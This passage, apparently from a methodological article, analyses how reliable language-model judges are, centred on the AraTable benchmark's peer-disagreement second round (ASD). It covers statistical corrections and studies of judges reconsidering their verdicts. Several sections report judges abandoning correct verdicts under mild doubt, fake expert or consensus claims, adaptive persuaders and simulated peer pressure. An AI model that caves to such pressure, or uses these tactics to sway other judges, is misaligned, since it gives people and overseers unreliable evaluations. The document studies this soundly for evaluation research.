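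Those estimates are uncertain too, and Lee and colleagues' main addition is a confidence interval that takes this into account. Leaving out small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected score is

$$\frac{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + (1-p)^2\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + p^2\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of test answers, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of bad and good answers in the calibration set. Having the judge grade more test answers shrinks only the first term in the numerator. The denominator makes the whole expression larger when the judge is poor.

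In Lee and colleagues' example, about 200 human-labelled answers bring the interval's width below 0.1. The judge has $q_0=0.7$ and $q_1=0.9$ and accepts 30 per cent of the answers. This case is favourable because the corrected accuracy is zero, so the part of the interval below zero is cut off. If the judge accepted half the answers, 200 labels split equally between good and bad answers would give a width of about 0.21. In Lee and colleagues' test on real human preferences, the average widths for six models ranged from 0.18 to 0.27.

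Even with a very good judge, the corrected score's margin of error may be larger than the gap the correction is meant to remove. With both rates at 0.95, a strong model scoring 0.79 and 100 labels of each kind, the gap is 2.9 points, but the corrected score has a margin of about four points either way, no matter how many answers the judge grades.

In this case, it is best to label roughly three good answers for every bad one, because the judge makes most of its mistakes on good answers. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first to find the right proportion.

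A team with a limited budget for human labels could also skip the judge and use the labels to estimate the model's accuracy directly. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches, assuming that the judge can grade an unlimited number of further answers. If $q_1$ and $q_0$ are equal, they must be above about 0.85 for the corrected judge to be more precise than the direct estimate. At 0.95, the corrected judge is more precise for any model whose true accuracy is between about 6 and 94 per cent. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier test.

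The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the calibration set and the new answers. Lee and colleagues prove that the method still works if the share of good answers changes, while several alternatives don't. Jain and colleagues make a similar assumption in their correction, which estimates the error rates of 14 judges and the accuracy of 14 target models together. With human labels for five target models, its largest error was 1.2 points, compared with 17.6 for the worst single judge.

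AraTable shows why this assumption is risky. 4O graded Jais's full answers much more harshly than the short versions of the same answers. Its error rates evidently depended on length, so rates estimated from short answers would have given the wrong correction for long ones. Lee and colleagues suggest grouping answers by features such as length, correcting each group separately and then averaging. This is expensive because every group needs its own human labels.

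A team using ASD would have to estimate the rates from the final verdicts, since the second round changes some of them.

### How small a gap can a test detect?

The signed gap is an exact figure for how a judge did on one set of answers. But people usually want to know how the judge will do on other answers, and a small gap may then be due to chance in which questions the test included.

The judge and the raters grade the same answers, so the appropriate test is a paired one. McNemar's test uses only the answers on which they disagree. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), a study that applies the test to pairs of measurements, gives the statistic as

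$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* also explains that the other answers are ignored because they contain no information about a difference. At the usual 5 per cent level, a value above 3.84 counts as evidence of a real gap.

The judge with $b=10$ and $c=30$ on 390 answers has a gap of −5.1 points. The statistic is $19^2/40$, or about 9, which is clear evidence that the judge is stricter than the raters. The paired comparison has a margin of error of about three points. A test that treated the two sets of verdicts as coming from different answers would have a margin of about seven points and would not detect the gap.

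The same test can check whether ASD improved a judge's verdicts if $b$ and $c$ are the numbers of corrective and corrupting revisions. With 12 corrective and 4 corrupting revisions, the statistic is $7^2/16$, or about 3.1, which isn't quite high enough to rule out luck, even though corrections outnumber corruptions three to one.

Small test sets can detect only large differences, as *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) warned about language research. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the smallest difference that a paired test would detect 80 per cent of the time. When the gap is small, this difference is about $2.8\sqrt{s/n}$, where $s$ is the share of answers on which the judge and the raters disagree and $n$ is the number of answers.

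AraTable has 15 questions for each of 26 Wikipedia tables, 10 tables from other real-world sources and five tables that a language model generated. If a judge and the raters disagree on 10 per cent of one target model's answers, the limits are:

| Dataset | Answers per target model | Effect of one answer on the gap | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 390 | 0.3 points | 4.5 points |
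| Other real-world | 150 | 0.7 points | 7.2 points |
| Model-generated | 75 | 1.3 points | 10.2 points |

Detecting a two-point gap this reliably would take nearly 2,000 answers. On the 75 answers about generated tables, a judge with $b=2$ and $c=8$ would have a gap of −8 points, but McNemar's statistic would be only 2.5.

Kotawala found the same difficulty on a public leaderboard that compares models on shared questions. Of 40 comparisons between pairs of models, seven had a difference of two points or less, and the test sets were too small to detect any of those seven reliably. All the differences above five points were large enough to detect reliably.

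Answers about the same table may also share a difficulty, such as an ambiguous column heading, in which case 15 answers contain less information than 15 unrelated ones. Kotawala adjusts for this by dividing the number of answers by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of answers in each cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation of the differences within it. With 15 answers per table and a correlation of 0.05, the 390 Wikipedia answers would count as about 229 unrelated ones. On another leaderboard, grouping questions by subject raised the number of unreliable comparisons from four to six out of nine.

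Failing to find a gap is different from showing that there isn't one. In the example where $b$ and $c$ are both 20, the observed gap is zero, but the data are also compatible with a true gap of three points in either direction. Like the gap itself, McNemar's test shows no difference whether $b$ and $c$ are both 20 or both 191, even though in the second case the judge is wrong about almost everything. Readers need the values of $b$ and $c$ to tell these cases apart, but Alshaikh and colleagues report only assigned accuracies, which give just the difference between $b$ and $c$.

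## How much did the method close the gap in the study that introduced it?

In the AraTable study by Alshaikh and colleagues, ASD reduced the mean absolute gap between the judges' scores and the human raters' scores by about four fifths, from 3.9 percentage points to 0.8 across all reported comparisons. On two of the three datasets, Qwen's total scores after ASD matched the raters' to the nearest point for every model. These are large improvements, but the study had no control that could show whether the peer label caused them, and it reports no separate result for fact-verification questions.

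### The test

AraTable's 41 tables form three datasets: Wikipedia tables (390 questions), tables from other real-world sources such as government portals (150) and model-generated tables (75). No table has more than 40 rows, because Jais couldn't handle longer ones. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model than the judge 4O, drafted 30 questions for each table. Three people checked each answer against the table, and the team kept 15 questions per table: five answered with a single entry, five that require reasoning over several entries, and five true/false statements.

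The target models were Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large and Jais 70B. Each received the table as plain text and an instruction to answer only from it, without explanation. Jais's replies went to the graders in both short and full form, so each dataset has five sets of answers. Neither judge had answered the questions.

### Before and after

The table shows the raters' scores as percentages and each judge's signed gap in percentage points before and after ASD. The last column shows the mean absolute gap over the five sets of answers.

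| Dataset | Measure | Llama | DeepSeek | Mistral | Jais, short | Jais, full | Mean absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Raters' score | 71 | 79 | 72 | 49 | 49 | |
| | Qwen's gap | −2 → 0 | −2 → 0 | −1 → 0 | +2 → 0 | +3 → 0 | 2.0 → 0 |
| | 4O's gap | −2 → −2 | −4 → 0 | −3 → 0 | −3 → 0 | −15 → −5 | 5.4 → 1.4 |
| Other real-world | Raters' score | 60 | 75 | 64 | 31 | 31 | |
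| | Qwen's gap | −1 → 0 | −2 → 0 | 0 → 0 | +7 → 0 | +5 → 0 | 3.0 → 0 |
| | 4O's gap | −5 → −2 | −7 → 0 | −3 → 0 | −5 → 0 | −16 → −5 | 7.2 → 1.4 |
| Model-generated | Raters' score | 67 | 75 | 68 | 45 | 45 | |
| | Qwen's gap | +1 → 0 | +1 → 0 | +4 → 0 | +8 → +4 | +7 → +3 | 4.2 → 1.4 |
| | 4O's gap | 0 → 0 | −2 → 0 | +1 → 0 | +2 → +2 | −4 → +2 | 1.8 → 0.8 |

Of the 30 gaps, 26 shrank and none grew. Two of the four that stayed the same were zero to begin with.

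ASD cut five of the six average differences from human judgements by two thirds or more. Only 4O's average on the generated tables fell by close to half, so Alshaikh and colleagues understate the result when they write that ASD "roughly halves" the average difference.

The full Jais answers account for much of 4O's improvement, including half of the total reduction in its gaps on the Wikipedia tables. Including them also gives Jais twice the weight of any other model. But the improvement doesn't depend on these long answers. Without them, 4O's mean absolute gap still falls from 3.0 points to 0.5 on the Wikipedia tables and from 5.0 to 0.5 on the other real-world tables.

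ASD changed the scores much more than the ranking. Before the second round, both judges already put DeepSeek first and Jais last on every dataset, as the raters did. They also ranked Mistral and Llama in the right order, except that 4O scored them equally on the Wikipedia tables. A team could have skipped the second round if it only wanted to know which model was best, but not if it wanted to report how often each model was right, at least with 4O as the judge.

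Some of the improvements amount to only a few answers. On the generated tables, one answer equals 1.3 percentage points, so each published percentage converts to an exact number of answers. Over all five sets, 4O's totals there differed from the raters' by six answers before ASD and by two afterwards. The apparent halving is therefore a net change of four answers out of 375.

On the Wikipedia tables, one percentage point is about four answers, so a gap that rounds to zero can be up to three answers.

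Qwen had less of a gap to close there. Its largest first-round gap was three points, which is probably too small to detect reliably with 390 answers, so some of its gaps could easily be due to chance. 4O's 15-point gap on the full Jais answers is too large to attribute to chance. It amounts to about 58 answers, a difference that would be statistically significant under McNemar's test however the individual verdicts were distributed.

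### Did the judges just copy each other?

Two judges can change their scores by deferring to each other, without checking anything. The totals rule out the simplest version of this.

On DeepSeek's Wikipedia answers, Qwen first accepted 77 per cent and 4O accepted 75 per cent. Both finished at 79 per cent, which was also the raters' figure. Adopting the other model's verdict in every conflict would have left Qwen at 75 per cent and 4O at 77 per cent.

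A judge can raise its total only by accepting answers that it had rejected and the other judge had accepted. Qwen must have done this for at least 2 per cent of DeepSeek's answers, and 4O for at least 4 per cent. These two groups of answers cannot overlap, so the judges must have disagreed on at least 23 or so answers, although their first totals differed by only about eight. Overall, each judge changed more rejections to acceptances than acceptances to rejections.

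The judges became stricter with Mistral on the generated tables, so the leniency wasn't a general habit. Qwen first accepted 54 of the 75 answers and 4O accepted 52. Both finished at 51, again the raters' figure, so each must have withdrawn approval from answers that the other had rejected. As few as four conflicts could produce this result. Judges could produce both this pattern and the earlier one by rereading the answers and applying the rubric, but could produce neither by simply swapping or copying verdicts.

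### The same answers in two lengths

A sound judge should score the short and full forms of Jais's replies alike. The human raters did so for every type of question on all three datasets.

Before ASD, 4O failed this check on all three datasets. Its score for the full answers was 12 points lower on the Wikipedia tables, 11 points lower on the other real-world tables and 6 points lower on the generated ones. On the Wikipedia tables alone, its verdict on at least about 45 answers changed depending on how much text surrounded them.

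ASD reduced these differences to 5, 5 and 0 points. 4O was therefore still sensitive to padding on the two larger datasets, even after Qwen's verdicts had prompted it to reread many of the replies. Qwen's scores for the two forms never differed by more than two points.

This check is useful because nobody has to decide whether the answers are right. A team could run it on a new judge by adding filler to a set of short replies and grading both versions. But it detects only differences caused by the padding, so it would miss a judge that is too lenient with both versions. Before ASD, Qwen gave Jais's short and full answers fairly similar scores on the other real-world tables, 38 and 36 per cent, while the raters gave both 31.

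The check also depends on how faithfully people extracted the short answers. If they had tidied up a muddled reply, the short version would have deserved a better score than the full one. The raters' identical totals suggest this was rare.

### Fact verification on its own

Alshaikh and colleagues break down the raters' scores by question type, but not the judges' scores. The gaps between raters and judges therefore combine fact verification (true/false statements) with single-entry and reasoning questions. Fact verification makes up a third of the answers, or 130, 50 and 25 per target model on the three datasets.

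The question types differ greatly in difficulty. On the Wikipedia tables, DeepSeek was right on 96 per cent of single-entry questions, 82 per cent of true/false statements and 59 per cent of reasoning questions. On the other real-world tables, Llama was right on 86 per cent of single-entry questions but only 20 per cent of reasoning questions. A judge with constant error rates can therefore look strict on the easy types and lenient on the hard ones, just as it can with strong and weak models. These effects can cancel out in the total.

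For example, the raters accepted 64 per cent of Jais's single-entry answers on the Wikipedia tables, 53 per cent of its true/false answers and 30 per cent of its reasoning answers. Suppose a judge rejects 5 per cent of good answers and accepts 5 per cent of bad ones. Its expected gap would be −1.4 points on single entries, −0.3 on true/false statements and +2.0 on reasoning. The overall gap would be about 0.1 points, which rounds to zero.

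True/false replies might be the easiest to grade, since the judge only has to work out whether the reply means yes or no. If so, the judges may have had little to correct on those replies, and most of the improvement may come from numbers, lists and names. The only conflict Alshaikh and colleagues print is about a number. Their results are compatible with either a large improvement on fact verification or almost none.

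### How close were the individual verdicts?

Qwen matched the raters' totals to the nearest point for all five sets of answers on both the Wikipedia tables and the other real-world tables. Errors in opposite directions can produce equal totals, but they are unlikely to cancel by chance in all ten cases.

Suppose Qwen still disagreed with the raters on 5 per cent of a model's 150 real-world answers after ASD, with errors equally likely in both directions. It would then accept exactly as many answers as the raters only about 15 per cent of the time. Rounding makes a published match somewhat more likely, and the two Jais sets aren't independent, but a run of matches this long would still be very unlikely. So Qwen's individual verdicts were probably very close to the raters', unless something other than chance balanced its errors.

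This is a surprisingly good result. ASD can't fix shared errors, so near-perfect verdicts from Qwen would mean that the first round had almost no shared errors and that Qwen decided nearly every conflict correctly.

A result this good needs a test on held-out answers, meaning answers set aside until the rubric and prompts are settled, but Alshaikh and colleagues report no such test. If a team adjusts a prompt while looking at the human verdicts, the final scores will be closer to those verdicts than they would be on new answers. Nothing indicates that this happened here, but a held-out set would have ruled it out. The researchers also report only one set of results for each judge, so it's unclear how much the scores would vary if the judges graded the same answers again.

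### What did the peer label contribute?

The improvement could have come from the peer label, from the instruction to argue from the rubric, or just from judging a second time. The study can't separate these explanations because it has no condition in which the judges reconsider alone.

Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, ran this control on a different task. Seven language-model judges decided whether computer programs were correct, first independently and then again under several conditions. On 280 programs that were usable in every condition, the seven judges were initially unanimous 43 per cent of the time. Unanimity rose as follows:

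| Second round | Programs with a unanimous verdict |
|---|---|
| Judges look again, with no information about peers | 84% |
| Judges see random verdicts with stock justifications | 78% |
| Judges see their peers' real verdicts, without reasoning | 90% |
| Judges see their peers' real verdicts and reasoning | 94% |

Most of the convergence therefore occurred without any peers. The real verdicts added six points to the gain from a second look, and the reasoning added another four. The share of individual verdicts that changed was also nearly the same in every condition, at 10 to 12 per cent. Hao and colleagues' results on multiple-choice questions were consistent with this, so a second look alone may account for much of ASD's effect.

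The random verdicts show that labels can influence a judge. On a slightly larger set of programs, about 90 per cent of the changes in that condition went towards the majority of the verdicts Shu had made up, leaving aside a few cases where those verdicts were tied. A similar figure for ASD would not measure the labels' influence, because a judge that changes a true/false verdict always moves to the peer label.

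Shu measured agreement among judges rather than closeness to human raters, and judges can agree with each other without agreeing with humans. On the 291 programs that stayed usable through three rounds of full debate, the majority verdict was right 91.8 per cent of the time before the debate and 92.4 per cent after it. The AraTable judges moved much further toward their standard. One likely reason is that they had a reference answer and a rubric to check against, whereas Shu's judges had to work out for themselves whether a program would run correctly. Shu's panel also had less room to improve, because it had to leave out many of the most contested programs after at least one judge gave an unreadable reply.

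A direct test of ASD would return the same conflicts to the same judges without the peer label. The prompt would also have to avoid saying that the judges disagreed, because with only two possible verdicts, mentioning a disagreement would reveal the peer's verdict. Including some answers on which the judges had agreed would help keep the repeated question from signaling a disagreement. Another version could attach false peer labels to some of those answers to measure how often a judge abandons a correct verdict just because of a supposed disagreement.

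### Has later work filled the gaps?

*Evaluating Arabic Large Language Models* (Alzubaidi, Alsuwaidi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 40 Arabic benchmarks, describes AraTable's tables, its three types of question and its use of ASD alongside human evaluation. The survey adds no new results for ASD, such as item-level agreement or a repeat of the experiment.

Most Arabic benchmarks that use language-model judges have not validated them in Arabic, according to the survey by Alzubaidi and colleagues, so AraTable's full set of human verdicts is an unusual strength. The exception they name is BALSAM, a collection of 78 language tasks, whose judge's scores correlated with human judgements at between 0.82 and 0.98.

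Correlations like those would not have revealed the problem that ASD was meant to fix. Before ASD, 4O's scores for the five sets of answers on the Wikipedia tables had a correlation of 0.97 with the raters' scores, even though 4O scored one set 15 points too low.

Alzubaidi and colleagues also warn about circular evaluation, which can happen when a judge resembles the models it grades or when a model has generated the test material. Neither AraTable judge belongs to the same family as a target model, but according to the survey, GPT-4o generated some of the tables, so 4O was grading answers about tables its own model had produced. Its average gap before ASD was smallest on those tables, at 1.8 points, against 5.4 and 7.2 on the others. With five tables, this could easily be a coincidence, and the judge had reference answers that people had checked.

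Alshaikh and colleagues have made the benchmark public, so other researchers can put its questions to new target models and run ASD with new judges. To measure item-level agreement, they would also need a human verdict on every reply. For the original replies, they would need the nine raters' individual verdicts, matched with those of Qwen and 4O from both rounds. People would have to grade any new replies.

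## When a judge reconsiders, does it move toward the right answer?

A second round brings a judge closer to the human raters only if it corrects more verdicts than it makes wrong. Alshaikh and colleagues don't report how many verdicts changed in each direction, so the best evidence comes from studies of models reconsidering under other conditions. Those studies mostly find that models abandon right answers too readily. But many of them challenged the model regardless of whether it was right, and disagreement from a real second judge is more informative than such a challenge.

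### Looking again with nothing new

The simplest way to have a model reconsider is to show it its own answer and ask it to check, without feedback, tools or a second opinion. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction. Huang and colleagues documented its failures on reasoning problems in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). Zhang tested it again, on models that were answering questions rather than judging answers.

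Revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no questions about a passage, for 10 of 28 on school maths problems, and for 9 of 26 on problems about whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. The passage questions are the most similar to an ASD judge's work, since they have only two possible answers and the model is given the evidence. One likely reason revision failed most often on them is that many models already had more than 80 per cent of the answers right, so there were more correct answers that revision could make wrong.

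A model that starts badly can gain a lot. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the maths problems rose from 17 to 43 per cent when it reconsidered. It corrected 381 wrong answers but also changed 44 right answers to wrong ones, almost a fifth of those it had originally got right.

The wording of the request also affected accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models the same passage questions and initial answers with five instructions, which ranged from strong encouragement to keep the answer to strong encouragement to change it. Average accuracy fell under all five, but least under a neutral instruction. Stronger encouragement to change the answer added more mistakes than corrections. Learning that another judge disagrees may have a similar effect in ASD, even though the prompt doesn't tell the judge to change its verdict.

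Choosing which answers to revise sometimes helped. Zhang trained a small program to make this choice from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. On the passage questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 81 per cent right initially, 72 per cent when it revised every answer, and 86 per cent when the program chose. But on the causal problems, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56 to 84 per cent, while letting the program choose left it at 56.

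ASD makes the same kind of choice but uses the peer's disagreement instead of the program. Zhang calls the program's results exploratory because the records don't always confirm that the tuning questions were separate from the test questions. Zhang could also check the paired answers behind the accuracy figures for only two of the 82 combinations of model and task.

### How much do verdicts change by chance?

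A judge may change its verdict just because it is asked again. Models normally pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. Any deliberation procedure has to do better than simply repeating the prompt.

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gave three judges the same prompts three times. One task, a form of factual verification with two labels, was to decide whether a summary was consistent with its source article. The paper measured each judge's agreement with itself by Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but can handle more than two sets of verdicts. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.33, a DeepSeek-R1 model 0.63 and Qwen3-32B 0.79.

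If a judge used the two labels equally often, those scores would mean that any two runs disagreed on about 34, 19 and 11 per cent of the summaries, respectively. On MT-Bench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61 per cent of the time.

Newer judges are more consistent, at least on some tasks. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, asked five judges from 2026 to pick the better of two answers, then sent the same prompts again. The judges repeated 91 to 98 per cent of their verdicts on general questions and 97 per cent or more on maths and science questions. The AraTable judges, 4O and Qwen, are older, so they may repeat their verdicts less often.

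Chance variation can make a procedure like ASD look effective even if the judges don't reflect at all. Suppose two judges grade 100 answers, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being right every time it grades an answer, independently of its earlier verdicts. On average they agree on the right verdict for 64 answers, agree on the wrong one for 4, and disagree on 32. If one judge grades those 32 again, it gets about 26 right, which raises its total from 80 to about 90 without any benefit from the rubric analysis or from reading the peer label.

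The improvement occurs because a disagreement often means the first verdict was wrong by chance, and a new attempt is usually right. In this example the result is the same as a majority vote of three independent verdicts, two from one judge and one from the other.

Real judges gain less than this from repetition because they repeat many of their mistakes. When Haldar and Hockenmaier took the majority of each judge's three verdicts on each summary, balanced accuracy rose from 59.1 to 61.4 per cent for Llama, from 69.8 to 72.3 for DeepSeek and from 79.4 to 80.6 for Qwen.

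Haldar and Hockenmaier also turned off random word choice, which makes a judge give the same verdict every time. Balanced accuracy was then 0.2 to 0.7 points lower than in an average single run. They describe this as a loss of performance, but the differences are no larger than the ordinary variation between runs.

### Nine judges under challenge

In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta measured what happens when someone challenges a judge's verdict. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on 14 judging tasks from six datasets. The tasks covered unsafe replies, toxic language, AI-written text, and hedging or refusal in replies about politics. Each task came in two versions, one with two labels and one with a scale from 1 to 5.

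After the judge gave its verdict, it received one of six kinds of challenge:

- **Mild doubt:** "Are you sure about that assessment? Please reconsider carefully."
- **Counterargument:** the challenger states the opposite verdict and argues for it.
- **Expert authority:** an expert with 15 years' experience supposedly reached the opposite verdict, and the challenge includes the expert's analysis.
- **Claimed consensus:** three independent reviewers supposedly reached the opposite verdict, each with an argument.
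- **Mixed:** the four challenges above take turns in random order.
- **Adaptive persuader:** another language model reads the conversation and writes a new argument each time.

Each challenge continued for ten turns. The table gives the share of verdicts that differed from the original after one turn and after ten. On the 1–5 scale, a change counts only if the score moved by at least two points.

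| Challenge | Two labels, one turn | Two labels, ten turns | 1–5 scale, one turn | 1–5 scale, ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Expert authority | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| Claimed consensus | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| Mixed | 21.7% | 37.1% | 8.5% | 23.7% |
| Adaptive persuader | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

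The figures for two labels after one turn are the most relevant to ASD. Mild doubt changed 14 per cent of those verdicts. Repeating the same prompt, with random word choice turned off where the model allowed it, changed 5 to 6 per cent on average. So most of the changes under mild doubt probably came from the challenge rather than chance.

Judges differed widely in how often they changed their verdicts. Averaged over the first four challenges, GPT-5 changed 32 per cent after one turn and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 7 per cent. A judge's consistency on repeated prompts poorly predicted how it would respond to pressure. Claude 4.6 Opus was the most consistent of the nine judges, changing only 2 per cent of its verdicts when nothing important in the prompt changed, but it changed 44 per cent under sustained pressure.

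Five of the six datasets had reference labels, so the researchers could tell which changes were corrective and which were corrupting. Under the first five kinds of challenge, 56 to 63 per cent of changes were corrupting, compared with 70 per cent under the adaptive persuader. Of the 60 combinations of dataset, scale and challenge, only three had a statistically significant majority of corrective changes, and all three used the 1–5 scale.

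Failing the test isn't enough to support the researchers' conclusion that challenges made the judges less accurate in the other 57 combinations. A combination with few changes, or with an even balance of good and bad ones, would also fail.

The 56 to 63 per cent is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the judge's verdicts were right at the start. If 80 per cent were right and the judge changed some at random, 80 per cent of the changes would be corrupting. A figure of 60 per cent would mean that the judge was about 2.7 times as likely to abandon a wrong verdict as a right one. It would have some ability to tell them apart, but not enough to offset the larger number of right verdicts at risk. If only 60 per cent had been right at the start, the same figure would mean the judge had no such ability.

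For most of the datasets, the researchers deliberately chose difficult items, either borderline cases or types of case on which judges were likely to be uncertain. When they repeated one two-label safety task with 100 ordinary items, the share of verdicts that changed over the conversation fell from 28 to 20 per cent under mild doubt and from 29 to 16 per cent under claimed consensus. The adaptive persuader changed about 70 per cent of verdicts in both samples.

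None of the datasets in *Jagged Judges* tests factual verification, and the judges had no reference answers to check. They changed their verdicts most often when asked to spot AI-written text, where they had little to go on except style. With two labels to choose from, mild doubt eventually changed 41 per cent of those verdicts, and a claimed consensus changed 71 per cent. A judge comparing "Rome" with a reference answer of "Rome" should be much less likely to change its verdict, although the paper didn't test this.

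### Does another judge's verdict sway a judge?

All the challenges in *Jagged Judges* except mild doubt came with arguments, whereas an ASD judge sees only the peer label. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, tested a setup closer to ASD. Six open models, most of them small, decided whether content was unsafe, then decided again after reading short messages from six simulated peers. The messages gave no reasons, only a choice, such as "Ava: My current choice is A."

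Hu and Qu also ran a control in which the six peers were present but declined to comment. When judging alone, the models had wrongly marked 36 per cent of harmless items as unsafe. This rose to 57 per cent with silent peers and to 88 per cent when all the peers gave the wrong label.

ASD has only one peer, which should have less influence than six. In a smaller experiment with four of the models, Hu and Qu varied how many peers gave the wrong label on harmless items that a model had first judged safe. One wrong peer raised the share that the model switched to unsafe by about 12 percentage points, and with six wrong peers the model switched 96 per cent of the time.

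The models were much more willing to change in one direction. They adopted a peer label of "unsafe" 75 per cent of the time and a label of "safe" 17 per cent of the time. (These figures include both right and wrong labels, and different items make up the two groups.)

A lean like this could close a gap with human raters even if the judge couldn't identify its own mistakes. 4O was usually too strict before ASD, so if it tended to become more lenient when it reconsidered, its scores would have moved toward the raters' regardless of which rejections were wrong. Its total for Mistral on the generated tables became stricter in the second round, so a lean can't be the whole explanation, but it could still have contributed to 4O's larger improvements.

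Other evidence suggests that language-model judges do not generally defer to majority opinion. Lukassen and colleagues added a sentence to some prompts claiming that 60 to 90 per cent of people preferred the worse of two answers. They counted a judge as biased if, allowing for statistical uncertainty, the sentence changed at least 5 per cent of verdicts beyond what repetition alone would change. None of the five judges from 2026 was biased by this measure.

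They also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. The claimed majority biased five of them. One of the ordinary judges, Qwen3.8-27B, changed 6 per cent of its verdicts beyond chance, while two typed models built on it changed 26 and 27 per cent. The experiment can't show why, because the typed models were trained differently and gave no explanation, and either difference could have made them easier to sway.

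Hu and Qu's smaller test of OpenAI models also found that some models are much more easily swayed by peers than others. When six peers gave the wrong answer, GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 78 to 95 per cent of the harmless items it had first judged safe, depending on the dataset. GPT-4.1-mini did so on only 8 to 20 per cent and the newer GPT-5.4-mini on 12 to 58 per cent, so a later release isn't necessarily more resistant. GPT-4o-mini, the most easily swayed of the three, is a smaller relative of 4O, which often adopted a single peer's wrong answer in Hao and colleagues' experiment.

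Lukassen and colleagues' result may not carry over to ASD, even for recent judges. Their judges read the claim about the majority before giving a verdict, so they had no earlier verdict to reconsider. The claim was also an incidental sentence that a judge could ignore. An ASD prompt presents the disagreement as the only reason to look again and tells the judge to consider the other verdict.

Lukassen and colleagues' false majorities always supported the worse answer, and Hu and Qu's main comparison used only wrong labels. These results therefore measure how much harm peers can do when they are wrong, but not how much they can help when they are right. A judge that never responds to peer labels avoids this harm but also gets no benefit from correct labels.

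### Do written reasons expose mistakes?

ASD requires a judge to give reasons from the rubric. A wrong verdict is probably hard to justify this way, and the judge might detect the mistake while writing.

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, found little sign that judges move toward the right answer when they reconsider. They collected 2,205 pairs of replies in seven languages and had people choose the better reply in each pair, or call it a tie, on five criteria including truthfulness. Twelve language-model judges then compared the same pairs on the same criteria, with and without writing a reason before each verdict. The researchers scored the judges' agreement with the human choices from 0 to 100, giving the three possible verdicts equal weight.

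When judges assessed all five criteria in one prompt, writing reasons raised the average score by 1.4 points. When each criterion had its own prompt, writing reasons lowered the average by 1.5 points overall and by 4.6 points on truthfulness. The improvement with the single prompt came largely from three weak judges that often failed to give a readable verdict. Writing reasons made their verdicts readable more often, and their scores rose by 7 points on average, while six of the other nine judges got worse.

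The judges' written reasons also usually supported their verdicts when those verdicts were wrong. Mikhailov and colleagues showed people 390 of the reasons, without the replies or the verdicts, and asked which choice each one supported. When the judge's verdict was wrong, people identified that verdict from 87 per cent of the reasons and the right one from only 2 per cent. The judges had therefore argued for the wrong answer, rather than reasoning correctly and then writing down the wrong label by mistake.

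Checking only whether a judge's reasons match its verdict would miss nearly all of these mistakes. In an automatic comparison, however, reasons for wrong verdicts covered 21 to 23 per cent of the points in people's own explanations, against 36 to 39 per cent for right verdicts. This comparison helps only if someone has already written down the correct reasoning.

In this study, a judge's answer is "wrong" if it differs from one annotator's choice, which a second person had reviewed. Some of those choices were matters of taste, such as which reply sounded more natural, and a judge might have had good reasons to choose differently. AraTable's verdicts depend less on taste.

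### Why ASD might turn out differently

In ASD, unlike in these procedures, the judge sees a peer label from a real second judge, has to consider the case for both verdicts, and rereads the rubric with a reference answer available. No study cited here isolates the effect of any of these differences.

Using a real second judge is the change most likely to reverse the result. In *Jagged Judges*, the challenger opposed every verdict, right or wrong, so a challenge gave the judge no information about whether it had made a mistake. A competent peer objects more often to wrong verdicts than to right ones.

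Suppose a judge grades 1,000 answers and gets 900 right. When challenged, it abandons 10 per cent of its right verdicts and 30 per cent of its wrong ones. A challenger that disputes every verdict will cause 90 corrupting changes and 30 corrective ones, so 75 per cent of the changes are corrupting. If a real peer instead disputes 80 of the right verdicts and 60 of the wrong ones, the judge makes 8 corrupting changes and 18 corrective ones, so only 31 per cent are corrupting. The judge is just as easy to sway in both cases, but the peer challenges most of the wrong verdicts and few of the right ones.

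The advantage could still disappear if the disputed answers are especially hard for the judge, and *Jagged Judges* contains evidence that they are. The more evenly its nine judges had first split on an item, the more likely they were to change their verdicts under challenge. The split predicted changes better than a judge's consistency when given the same prompt repeatedly. An ASD judge works only on disputed items. If it abandoned 30 per cent of its right verdicts and 40 per cent of its wrong ones on these items, it would make 24 changes in each direction and gain nothing.

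The reference answer could matter almost as much. An ASD judge can settle many conflicts by reading two short answers side by side, while a judge of AI-written text has nothing comparable to check. But having the evidence available isn't enough. Zhang's models could reread the passage for every yes-or-no question, and most still lost accuracy. In the safety tasks of *Jagged Judges*, the judges had a written policy in their prompts, much like a rubric, and still changed many verdicts. A rubric is also less useful when the dispute is about what one of its rules means, as with 4.50 and 4.51 per cent.

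Requiring a judge to consider both verdicts could help or hurt. Mikhailov and colleagues' judges argued only for the verdict they were about to give. A judge that also has to look for rules supporting the other verdict might find one it had overlooked. But it might also abandon a correct verdict, because it has to produce an opposing argument that a peer label alone wouldn't have supplied.

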